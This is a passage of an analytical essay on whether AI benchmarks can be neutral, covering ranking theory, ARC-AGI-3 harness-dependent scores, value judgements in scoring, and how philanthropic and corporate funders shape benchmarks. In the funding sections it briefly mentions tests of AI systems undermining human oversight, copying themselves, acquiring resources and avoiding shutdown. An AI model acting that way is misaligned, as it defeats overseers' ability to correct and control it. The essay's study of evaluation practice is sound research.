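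Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three models, so it doesn't explain the reversal between A and B in the coding and science example. It also doesn't apply to a weighted average of scores, which uses the size of each gap as well as the order. Adding a third model can't change which of A and B has the higher average. But someone has to decide how many points in coding a point in science is worth, and ranking was supposed to avoid that judgement.

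Arrow's result is also less discouraging in practice, because real measures don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Rankings are called single-peaked if the models can be lined up, for example from smallest to largest, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Small models might rank highest on speed, large ones on accuracy and medium-sized ones on value for money. Majority voting on single-peaked rankings produces a consistent order. The three rankings in the table can't be single-peaked, because each model comes last on one measure, and a model in the middle of the line could never come last. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues checked, 1,426 were single-peaked in all 57 subjects.

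A consistent ranking still depends on which measures it includes. Time and length both measure efficiency, so in the HELM example they can together outweigh accuracy. Gordienko and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper in which Zhang and Hardt use Arrow's theorem to show that the more a benchmark's tasks differ in how they rank models, the less stable its overall ranking is when the set of models changes. A designer who wants to cover many abilities therefore can't also expect a ranking everyone can rely on. One response is to publish the separate scores and let readers choose. *Vote'n'Rank* includes methods for ranking models by a user's own priorities.

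### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The test setup can matter even more than the weights. ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. At each step the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means that the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, not that it played perfectly. A baseline set by the most efficient players would give lower scores for the same moves than one set by typical players.

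In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize uses for verified results and 13.3% on the public ones. The scores puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the official harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

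A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), describes the two problems with the harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had a record of its actions but not of the plan behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

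Zeng and colleagues raised the score much further. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Some of the gain may be luck, because they took every game on which the model scored below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

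ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the Standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, much as OpenAI had proposed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives scores and total costs for both:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
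|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Standard setup, going from medium to maximum reasoning adds 24 points. With the adapter, the same change makes almost no difference, and even medium reasoning scores higher and costs less than the best Standard result. In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

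Both scores are correct. The Standard score is useful for comparing models that run in the same software, while the adapter score is a better guide for a customer whose own software will preserve the model's reasoning. Word choice can also favour one score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, calls the adapter "a special test setup", while OpenAI would say that deleting a model's reasoning after every move is the unusual arrangement.

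Readers can make such distinctions only if they know which setup produced a score. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Floridi, 2026) notes that one model's score can change several-fold between harnesses, and proposes a standard record of which model ran in which harness. The record would also have to cover changes during a test, because some models can edit their own tools.

### Four meanings of neutrality

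People who disagree about whether a benchmark is neutral may be using the word differently. It can mean that the benchmark treats all models equally, that its scoring is unbiased, that its maker chose the subject impartially, or that people use its results impartially. A benchmark can be neutral in one of these senses but not the others.

Equal treatment is possible, but the designer has to say what should be equal. It can mean running every model in the same software or giving every developer the same chance to show its model at its best, and on ARC-AGI-3 the resulting scores can differ by 30 points or more. A benchmark can offer both by publishing a standard score and an adapted one, with the same limits on cost and attempts for every developer. Small developers may still be at a disadvantage if they can't afford to build a good adapter.

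Scoring can contain mistakes and still be unbiased, as long as they don't systematically favour particular models or a particular conclusion. Faulty checks that affect Models A and B equally leave their order in the coding test unchanged. But suppose the checks for ten of the 200 questions reject a style of code that only Model A uses, and A would otherwise have passed all ten. A's score drops from 82% to 77%, and B now leads with 79%.

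Testers can get close to unbiased scoring, and others can check how close they get. Testers can hide the models' names from human graders, have people with opposing views grade the same sample of answers, and compare how often each model's correct answers are marked wrong.

Nobody can choose a benchmark's subject fully impartially. A designer would need a complete list of abilities to sample from, and no such list exists. Even with one, the designer would have to decide whether writing a poem and repairing a bridge should count equally. Designers can still choose a subject before they know which models will do well on it, explain their reasons, and consult people who would have chosen differently. Several benchmarks from makers with different interests also test a wider range of abilities than one does, though they may all leave out the same abilities.

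People can use a benchmark impartially, but its maker can't guarantee that they will. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores, 62.7% in the Standard setup and 99.9% in a different one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says in its opening summary that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and doesn't mention the setup. The figure is accurate, but a reader who sees only that sentence won't learn about the lower score. A benchmark's maker can require users to name the setup next to the score. A government or company can also commit in advance to what it will do at each score, which makes it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome result.

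### The case against neutral benchmarks

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, conclude that "no benchmark is neutral". In their view, every benchmark intertwines technical decisions with decisions about what ought to matter. A test of "toxic" language, for example, has to define toxicity, and people disagree about the definition. They also argue that benchmarks change what they measure, because developers train and adjust their models to do well on them.

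Their review is a good guide to the arguments, but it can't show how common these views are among researchers. They started with well-cited critical papers, followed the citations, and kept only work that was mainly about problems with benchmarks. They generally left out papers that proposed new benchmarks, whose writers presumably have more confidence in benchmarking.

The claim that no benchmark is neutral is right about the choice of subject, but that choice doesn't necessarily bias the scoring. A committee might choose to test arithmetic for political reasons, but 17 × 24 would still be 408. The choice of subject and the scoring are harder to separate in tests of toxicity or fairness, because the answers are scored using a disputed definition of the subject itself. The claim therefore covers both tests whose results nearly everyone would accept and tests whose results depend on a contested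 judgement about every answer.

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that evaluations only seem neutral, and that governments and companies treat them as if they were technical standards, such as those for medical devices. Standards bodies bring together manufacturers, users, regulators and other experts to negotiate a standard, and evaluations then check whether products meet it. In AI, according to Abdu and Jacobs, the evaluations come first and replace that agreement. Companies can design the tests for their own products, and writing those tests then serves as proof of their expertise in areas such as child safety or elections. Abdu and Jacobs argue that this shifts authority away from lawmakers and from specialists in privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

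Abdu and Jacobs give the example of testimony to the US Senate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, said the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and called for funding to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation and giving technical experts in industry a central role. The testimony may have that effect, but Amodei's statement about testing can still be true. The faulty answer keys, leaked questions and unreported errors in well-known benchmarks are good evidence for it.

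Their essay examines how companies and officials talk about evaluations, but it doesn't measure how often a test has replaced a public decision. They don't think turning evaluations into formal standards would be enough, because industry has often dominated standards bodies too, and a formal label could give weak tests more authority. They want public representatives and experts on the relevant harms to settle the goals before testers measure progress towards them.

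ARC Prize is a useful case for Abdu and Jacobs's argument because it is open about its political aims. They quote its statement that benchmarks are "both technical tools and diplomatic levers", and its warning that benchmarks led by China could put American companies at a disadvantage. These aims are a reason to ask whether Chinese models get the same setups, limits and opportunities to submit results as American ones, but they are not evidence that ARC Prize miscounts the moves in a game.

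### Can values choose the question without biasing the answer?

The German sociologist Max Weber defended a similar distinction for the social sciences in a 1904 essay. He accepted that researchers' values decide what they study, since they can't study everything and choose what matters to them. But he argued that a sound proof must convince even someone who rejects the researcher's ideals.

A supporter of strict AI laws may build a benchmark that tests dangerous biological knowledge, while someone who wants hospitals to adopt AI quickly may build one that tests diagnosis. Each has chosen a subject that may help their cause. But if the questions have clear answers, either of them could run the other's test and get the same scores the other did.

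The best-known objection, which philosophers call the argument from inductive risk, concerns how much evidence is enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one must decide that the remaining risk of error is small enough, and that depends on how bad an error would be. In Rudner's examples, people rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

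Suppose a model's test results suggest a probability p that it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Let M be the cost of releasing a dangerous model and F the cost of holding back a harmless one. Holding the model back has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F/(F + M)

If releasing a dangerous model is as bad as withholding a safe one, the model should be withheld when the probability that it is dangerous is above 50%. If releasing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. When the probability is 10%, a developer who uses the first threshold will release the model, and a government that uses the second will want to stop it. They agree on the evidence and neither has made a mistake in reasoning, but the right pass mark is different for each because their values differ.

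The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. This is good, if limited, advice for benchmarks. Testers can publish a score with its standard error, and each reader can apply a threshold that fits the consequences of a mistake.

But the score already depends on many smaller decisions. Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply, and argued that reporting a probability already means accepting that it is correct. Heather Douglas developed the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer. Experts who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Scientists have to decide whether to count the unclear cases as tumours long before they reach a conclusion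 about dioxin, and their choice can make it look too dangerous or too safe.

Benchmark designers also face unclear cases, such as questions whose answers experts dispute. Suppose 18 of 100 questions are disputed, and a model gets 60 of the undisputed questions and 6 of the disputed ones right. It scores 66% if the designer keeps all the questions and 73% if the designer drops the disputed ones. Keeping them understates the model's ability if the answer key is wrong, but dropping them makes the test too easy if the key is right and the questions are just unusually hard. A designer who is mainly worried about missing a dangerous ability has a reason to drop them, while one who is mainly worried about exaggerated claims for AI has a reason to keep them.

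Values can also affect the penalty for a wrong answer, written as ℓ in the formula for a model's average error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town with winds of 100 km/h or miss it, leaving winds of 20 km/h. If the penalty is the square of the error, a forecast of 60 km/h receives a penalty of 1,600 either way. A forecast of 100 km/h receives no penalty if the storm hits and 6,400 if it misses, an average of 3,200. The 60 km/h forecast therefore scores better on average, even though that wind speed will not occur. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar problem with WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather models. Some high-scoring models produce blurred forecasts for longer periods, and the usual measures penalise errors on rare events such as storms too lightly. A lower average error may suit an energy company planning its supply, but an emergency service may prefer a model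 that gives clearer storm warnings, even if it also gives more false alarms.

The argument from inductive risk therefore refutes the strongest version of Weber's reply, that values have no influence once the question is chosen. It doesn't make every result a matter of opinion, because Douglas distinguishes between using values to decide how much evidence is enough and using them as if they were evidence. A designer may require stronger evidence before declaring a model safe because a mistake could kill people, but must not mark a correct answer wrong because a low score would help to pass a law.

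Outsiders can check whether the remaining choices matter. They can rescore the test with and without the disputed questions, with other weights and under another setup. If Model A leads in every reasonable version, people with different values can agree that it is ahead. If the leader changes, as in the coding and science example, they can at least see which choice they disagree about. This takes work, because six choices with two reasonable options each give 64 versions of the test. It also requires the answers to individual questions, which many leaderboards don't publish.

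## How philanthropic funders shape what gets measured

Whoever pays for a benchmark can influence what it measures before anyone writes a question. Funders matter more as tests get harder, because replacing a saturated benchmark usually costs more than making the original, sometimes over a million dollars, and few university groups can pay for that themselves.

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for many such tests. According to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile of one of its founders, it mainly distributes money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and is among the largest philanthropic funders of work to reduce risks from AI. It publishes its calls for proposals and many of its grants, so outsiders can trace one of its concerns from a call for proposals, through a grant, to a score in a government report.

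### The 2023 call for proposals

In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw some of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, announced two calls for proposals (Cotra, 2023). The first was for benchmarks that test agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps. The second was for other studies of AI's effects on the world.

Open Philanthropy's benchmark call, *Request for proposals*, starts from a disagreement among experts. Some expected agents to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few sectors. Existing benchmarks couldn't settle the matter, because people with very different views of AI's effects could expect the same scores. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the most worried third of participants gave a median estimate of 7.5% for the chance that AI would cause human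 extinction by 2100, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best model in 2030 to score about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU.

Open Philanthropy therefore wanted tests that would show whether and when agents could do any of the following:

- replace or outperform people in professions that employ a large share of workers
- cause destruction on a large scale, for example by stealing billions of dollars or killing thousands of people
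- greatly speed up technological research, especially research on AI itself

The funder gave priority to benchmarks whose tasks resemble real work, include some with serious consequences, and allow scores to rise gradually as models improve. In exchange, it was willing to accept tests that were expensive, hard to repeat exactly, or dependent on human graders. It would even consider a benchmark of only ten or twenty tasks. These preferences affect how precisely capabilities are measured as well as which ones are measured, since a score of 50% on 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

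Open Philanthropy ruled out tests of a model's values, ethics or fairness, and tests of whether it refuses harmful requests. It also ruled out building tools that put models to beneficial use, such as helping doctors or improving translation into less common languages. A test of how well an agent does a doctor's work could still have qualified, because medicine is a real profession.

Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024 after paying out $25 million. Cotra told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the call was "very opinionated", very detailed and very narrow. Open Philanthropy paid out another $2 million to $3 million through the companion call, which covered everything from surveys to randomised trials. It was thus willing to fund other kinds of evidence, but spent roughly ten times as much on the kind it had specified most closely.

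Cotra also said she preferred to develop detailed views of her own before making grants because she could then help applicants reshape a proposal into "the most awesome version of their idea", judged by her own goals. This is direct evidence that a funder can shape a project as well as choose among proposals. *ML Research Benchmark* (2024), which tests agents on AI research, acknowledges both Open Philanthropy's funding and Cotra's feedback during the work.

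Researchers also influenced the funder. Percy Liang of Stanford commented on a draft of the call and later led one of the projects funded through it. Consulting experts who may apply for the money is hard to avoid in a small field, but it gives them a say in what counts as a good proposal.

### From grants to a government report

Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* records that in March 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,946,250 for FutureHouse, a nonprofit that wants to build AI systems able to conduct scientific research. Four months later, FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions about practical biology. The questions test whether a model can find facts in papers and databases, read figures, correct laboratory protocols and work with DNA sequences.

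Another grant, of $2,937,000, went to Liang's project on the cyberattack skills of agents, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. In August 2024, Zhang, Perry and colleagues presented *Cybench*, a benchmark of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and thanked Open Philanthropy for its funding. Competition records show that the first human team to solve the hardest task took almost 25 hours. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

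Cybench fits the call well because its tasks are realistic, and its solving times and subtasks make gradual progress visible. But Good Ventures dates the grant to July 2024, a month before the paper appeared, so the team may have settled much of the design before the award.

Cyberattack benchmarks took up a large part of the budget. Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* lists $2,077,350 for another test of cyber operations. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,721,079 for one at the University of Maryland, and Straumli received $400,000 from Open Philanthropy. Together with the Stanford grant, these grants total $7.1 million, or 29% of the $25 million. The call also covered other topics, and Open Philanthropy recommended $1.7 million for the Center for Open Science to test how well models evaluate and replicate research.

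Governments soon began using LAB-Bench and Cybench. In late 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the American institute chose LAB-Bench because most public biology benchmarks tested textbook knowledge, on which models already roughly matched experts, so a few more points revealed little about risk. LAB-Bench tested practical work and included human scores for comparison.

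US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that, without external tools, the model did much worse than human experts on every part of LAB-Bench tested except reading tables. With tools, it beat them at questions about DNA and protein sequences. On Cybench, it solved 32.5% of the tasks (13), compared with 35% (14) for the best of the other models. The institutes warned against treating the results as a sign that any model was safe or ready for release. The December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) also has a section on LAB-Bench.

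For its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American government's institute used one public benchmark in each of four areas. Open Philanthropy had funded two of them, LAB-Bench and Cybench, through its 2023 call. A third, MLAgentBench, already existed, and Open Philanthropy had cited it as an example of an eligible project. The institute also used HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, even though Open Philanthropy had named it as an example of what it would not fund.

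The grants probably didn't put hacking on the government's agenda either. Other collections of hacking exercises were available, but Zhang, Perry and colleagues describe the main ones as high-school or university level. The most likely effect of the Stanford grant was to give the institute a harder public test.

LAB-Bench's funder, maker and users also had different purposes, so the funder's reason for paying did not determine how others interpreted the results. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Rodriques (2024) wrote in *LAB-Bench* that FutureHouse's goal was to automate scientific research and that the benchmark would measure progress towards it. The American institute used it to learn how the model's knowledge of biology might help someone cause harm. A rising score therefore meant progress to FutureHouse and a possible warning to Open Philanthropy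 and the government.

### The narrower call of 2025

By early 2025, Open Philanthropy considered some existing tests of dangerous abilities, such as LAB-Bench, saturated or close to it. It launched a new call, *Request for Proposals*, partly to replace them. When benchmarks saturate, a funder can choose again what to measure, and Open Philanthropy chose a narrower subject this time.

| | 2023 call | 2025 call, benchmark section |
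|---|---|---|
| Required subject | Consequential real-world tasks | Abilities relevant to a global catastrophe |
| Main abilities of interest | Common professions, large-scale destruction, technological research | AI research, mastering unfamiliar hostile environments, undermining human oversight, cyberattacks |
| Difficulty of the hardest tasks | A few hours or more for a typical expert | Probably days or more, and challenging for a world-class expert |
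| Other abilities | Eligible if the tasks were consequential | Eligible with a specific account of how the ability is needed for a catastrophe |

Open Philanthropy took a global catastrophe to mean harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives. It wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, so that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. It also preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, to tests of general abilities that might lead to them, such as programming.

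One grant's wording matches the funder's request. Open Philanthropy asked for cyber benchmarks that covered the entire "kill chain", meaning all the stages of an attack. In June 2025, it recommended $3,390,000 for a project led by Dawn Song to test models across the full kill chain, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call also offered money for work less tied to catastrophe: better statistics, uncontaminated versions of leading benchmarks, and safe ways to give outside testers access to models. This work can improve translation tests as much as cyberattack tests.

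### Epoch AI and its largest donor

A call for proposals pays for particular projects, but a funder can also support an entire organisation. The research group Epoch AI publishes its donations of $70,000 or more in Epoch AI's *Funders*. Added up by donor, the stated amounts from June 2022 to October 2026 are as follows:

| Donor | Total stated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
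| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| All | $50,056,707 | 100% |

One donation of $22.7 million in October 2026 accounts for almost half of Coefficient Giving's total. Without that month's donations, its share falls only to 93%, so the dependence is not new.

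Coefficient Giving provided 95.6% of the donations with stated amounts, but its share of Epoch AI's total income must be lower, because the list gives no amounts for a grant from Schmidt Sciences or for contracts with customers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the EU's AI Office and METR. If the grant and contracts together had brought in $10 million, for example, Coefficient Giving's share would be about 80%.

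Only one of the donor's donations to Epoch AI, $70,000 for improvements to the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, is explicitly for a benchmark. Most of the money is general support, which leaves Epoch AI more freedom than a grant for a specified test would. But an organisation that receives so much from one donor has a reason to avoid losing that funding, even if the donor never asks for anything.

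Epoch AI says that it neither lobbies nor recommends policies, and that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world. When choosing partners, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Editorial independence helps stop sponsors from changing unwelcome results, but it leaves open whether Epoch AI would have studied something else if hospitals or trade unions had provided most of its money.

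### METR's funders and personal ties

METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, names a more varied set of supporters, including the Audacious Project, several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. The list of supporters doesn't include Coefficient Giving, but it is incomplete. It also gives no amounts, so outsiders can't calculate any donor's share the way they can for Epoch AI.

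METR does not accept money from AI companies. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, and METR's *Why donate?* repeats this ban. Previously, METR was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their money made up less than half of its funding. The current rule makes METR less dependent on people whose employers it assesses. However, METR still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models, and they give it a lot of free compute.

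Open Philanthropy disclosed in a footnote to the 2023 call that Cotra, who led the call, was married to Paul Christiano. Christiano had founded and formerly run the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, but by then he worked for neither organisation. The call cited METR's tasks as an example of an eligible project and recommended METR's technical standard to applicants. Cotra, who now works at METR, had written that its team could not apply for the money because of the marriage.

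In 2024 METR disclosed that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was an unpaid adviser to METR and was married to the president of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy based its 2025 list of dangerous abilities partly on an essay by Karnofsky. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff members have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, and says these ties give them useful knowledge but can also create conflicts of interest.

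These ties are a good reason for disclosure and for grantmakers to let someone else decide on grants to their friends and relatives. They also make it more likely that people who already share a view of AI will design, fund and cite the tests, but they are not evidence that anyone changed a score.

Grant recipients did not all share the same outlook. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* reproduces the record of an $863,143 grant to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Cotra has said that she judged some renewals and familiar applicants in the wider AI safety programme by whether the person seemed committed to reducing the risk of an AI takeover. For the benchmark call she used detailed criteria instead, which gave outsiders like Narayanan a better chance.

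### Does this funding make catastrophe look central?

A critic can accept every score and still object to which tests were chosen. Suppose models improve equally at planning cyberattacks, drafting contracts and diagnosing illnesses. If funders pay only for tests of cyberattacks, the published results will show only the growing danger. Officials who rely on those results may spend more time on catastrophic risks and less on discrimination or on how hospitals could use the same models.

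Open Philanthropy's statements support part of this argument. It wanted policymakers to use the results when setting safety rules. In 2023 it wrote that even a global ban on developing the most advanced models could be warranted if agents were about to outperform people in all areas. Its 2025 call also refers to "if-then commitments", under which a company promises to act once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Whoever chooses the abilities in these commitments influences which dangers trigger a response.

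But the same passage calls strict measures a huge overreach if the fears turn out to be science fiction. Open Philanthropy said it wanted sceptics to worry more if agents scored well, and worried experts to worry less if agents scored badly. Whether a test can do both depends on how well each side expects agents to score.

One follow-up to the 2022 tournament asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median forecast was 28.3% among worried experts and 1% among sceptics. Suppose a reader thinks each group equally likely to be right about AI, and treats these medians as the chances of a positive finding under each view. After a positive finding, the probability that the worried group is right becomes

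0.283/(0.283 + 0.01) = 97%

If 2030 passes without one, it becomes

0.717/(0.717 + 0.99) = 42%

A positive finding would thus change this reader's mind far more than a negative one. That doesn't make the test biased, because the positive finding is also much less likely. The reader's overall chance of seeing one is about 14.7%, and

0.147 × 97% + 0.853 × 42% = 50%

Averaged over its possible results, an honest test leaves a careful reader's beliefs where they started. A funder therefore can't expect to shift those beliefs in a chosen direction just by paying for the test, even if its subject is alarming. It can do so if its grantees publish only the alarming results, or if readers treat the existence of a test as evidence that the danger is real.

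The calculation doesn't answer the objection about attention, because a reader can have accurate beliefs about cyberattacks and never think about discrimination. How serious that objection is depends on one sponsor's share of the whole field. Nonprofit staff made up only about 10% of the people behind the benchmarks that AI developers highlighted in 2025, so philanthropic funders don't decide what companies advertise. They probably have more influence on government tests of dangerous abilities. Two of the four public benchmarks in the government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from one funding call.

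### Do the tests speed up AI?

Other critics fear catastrophe at least as much as Open Philanthropy does, and worry that the tests bring it closer. A hard benchmark gives developers a target and shows them where their models fail. It can also attract investment by demonstrating that a model can do valuable work.

Both funders and grantees have acknowledged that benchmarks could speed up the development of dangerous AI. In its 2023 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy said there was a plausible argument that its benchmarks could accelerate "extremely powerful and dangerous AI", but judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. Zhang, Perry and colleagues wrote that releasing Cybench might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents. They released it anyway because similar tools were already public, defenders could use it to find weaknesses, and governments needed better evidence.

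LAB-Bench was created partly to help AI improve. After models had nearly saturated parts of it, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Edison Scientific, published a harder successor, *LABBench2*. They tell developers which weaknesses to fix and hope the new test will help advance AI tools for research.

Some of the money also went to people who build agents. For instance, Open Philanthropy gave $547,452 to a Carnegie Mellon project led by Graham Neubig, who had also co-founded a company that was developing a software agent. The 2023 call excluded projects mainly about improving agents, though a project could improve an agent incidentally while testing it. People who build agents know which tasks are hard for agents, which helps them write good tests, and they can use what they learn from those tests in their other work.

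Before announcing the calls, Cotra asked 47 people who worked on reducing extreme risks from AI whether the plan would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. One of the undecided thought there was a good chance that such tests would give people a false sense of security. The survey is reasonable evidence that the plan had support among people who shared the funder's main concern, but Cotra chose the sample, and it left out people who consider other harms from AI more serious.

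Nobody has measured how much these benchmarks accelerated AI. Rising scores don't show this, because developers had strong commercial reasons to improve at biology and programming anyway. Another public test probably has little effect when companies already run many private ones, but it may have more in a neglected subject where it is the first good test.

### What drug research shows about sponsors

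Medicine has much better evidence on whether sponsors affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, drew on 75 papers to compare drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reports in its abstract that studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked. If 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often (ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), though this estimate comes from only six papers.

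Standard checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that a sponsor can affect a study through the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, the choice of results to publish or the wording of the conclusions. For example, a company that compares its drug with a weak alternative can get a favourable result without any errors in the trial, so the choice of question alone can bias a body of evidence.

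The review is less clear about the size of the effect on measured benefits. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that the reviewers could not combine the other 19 papers that examined this, because the papers reported their data differently and their results varied.

The analogy between philanthropic funders and drug companies is imperfect. A drug company earns money if its product does well, but Coefficient Giving doesn't sell the models its grantees test. It is also harder to say which result Coefficient Giving would prefer. High scores on a test of cyberattacks might justify its concern about AI, while low scores might suggest there is still time to act. The Cochrane review would have put a drug trial funded by a charity in its comparison group. AI companies that pay for tests of their own models are much closer to drug manufacturers.

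The review shows that honest researchers using good methods can still produce a slanted literature. Even without a product to sell, a philanthropic funder may want to see a belief confirmed, and may have a programme that is easier to defend if the danger is real.

### What would count as evidence of biased results

The documents show that Open Philanthropy influenced which abilities were measured. It said publicly which abilities it wanted tested, ruled out other kinds of project in advance, and paid for benchmarks that met its criteria. The documents don't show that its grantees got biased results, because that would require evidence about the scores themselves.

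The low early scores on LAB-Bench and Cybench are weak evidence that the grantees weren't trying to cause alarm. A group with that aim would have preferred high scores, but Open Philanthropy had asked for hard tests, which produce low scores at first. METR's trial, in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, is somewhat better evidence because its finding went against expectations. Still, a few examples can't show how often unwelcome results go unpublished.

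A comparison like Cochrane's would need far more benchmarks than philanthropists have funded. Suppose that 50% of benchmarks with other sponsors, and 63.5% of those with philanthropic ones, supported some alarming conclusion, which is the same ratio of 1.27. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.635 × 0.365)/(0.635 − 0.5)² ≈ 207

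benchmarks in each group. With its expected grant sizes of $0.3 million to $3 million, the 2023 call could have paid for at most about 83.

Individual benchmarks are easier to check. Cybench's tasks and code are public, so a sceptic can run the same models and count the solved tasks, which is much cheaper than repeating a drug trial. Researchers with different funders can also test the same ability and compare results. If models look dangerous only on the tests that one funder paid for, the reason could be bias or better tests.

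Rerunning a test can't reveal results that someone withheld. Medical researchers register trials before starting them, so others can see which ones never reported results. A funder could likewise require benchmark makers to name the models and scoring rules in advance and to publish every result.

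## AI companies as sponsors, owners and reporters of benchmarks

AI companies have a more direct interest in benchmark scores than philanthropic funders do, because a high score helps sell a model. They can also play several roles at once. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, owned the questions, ran them on its own model and announced the result.

### A sponsor nobody had named

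Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written new, unpublished problems for it, many of which would take an expert hours or days. The best models of the time solved about 2% of the problems. The paper that introduced FrontierMath did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

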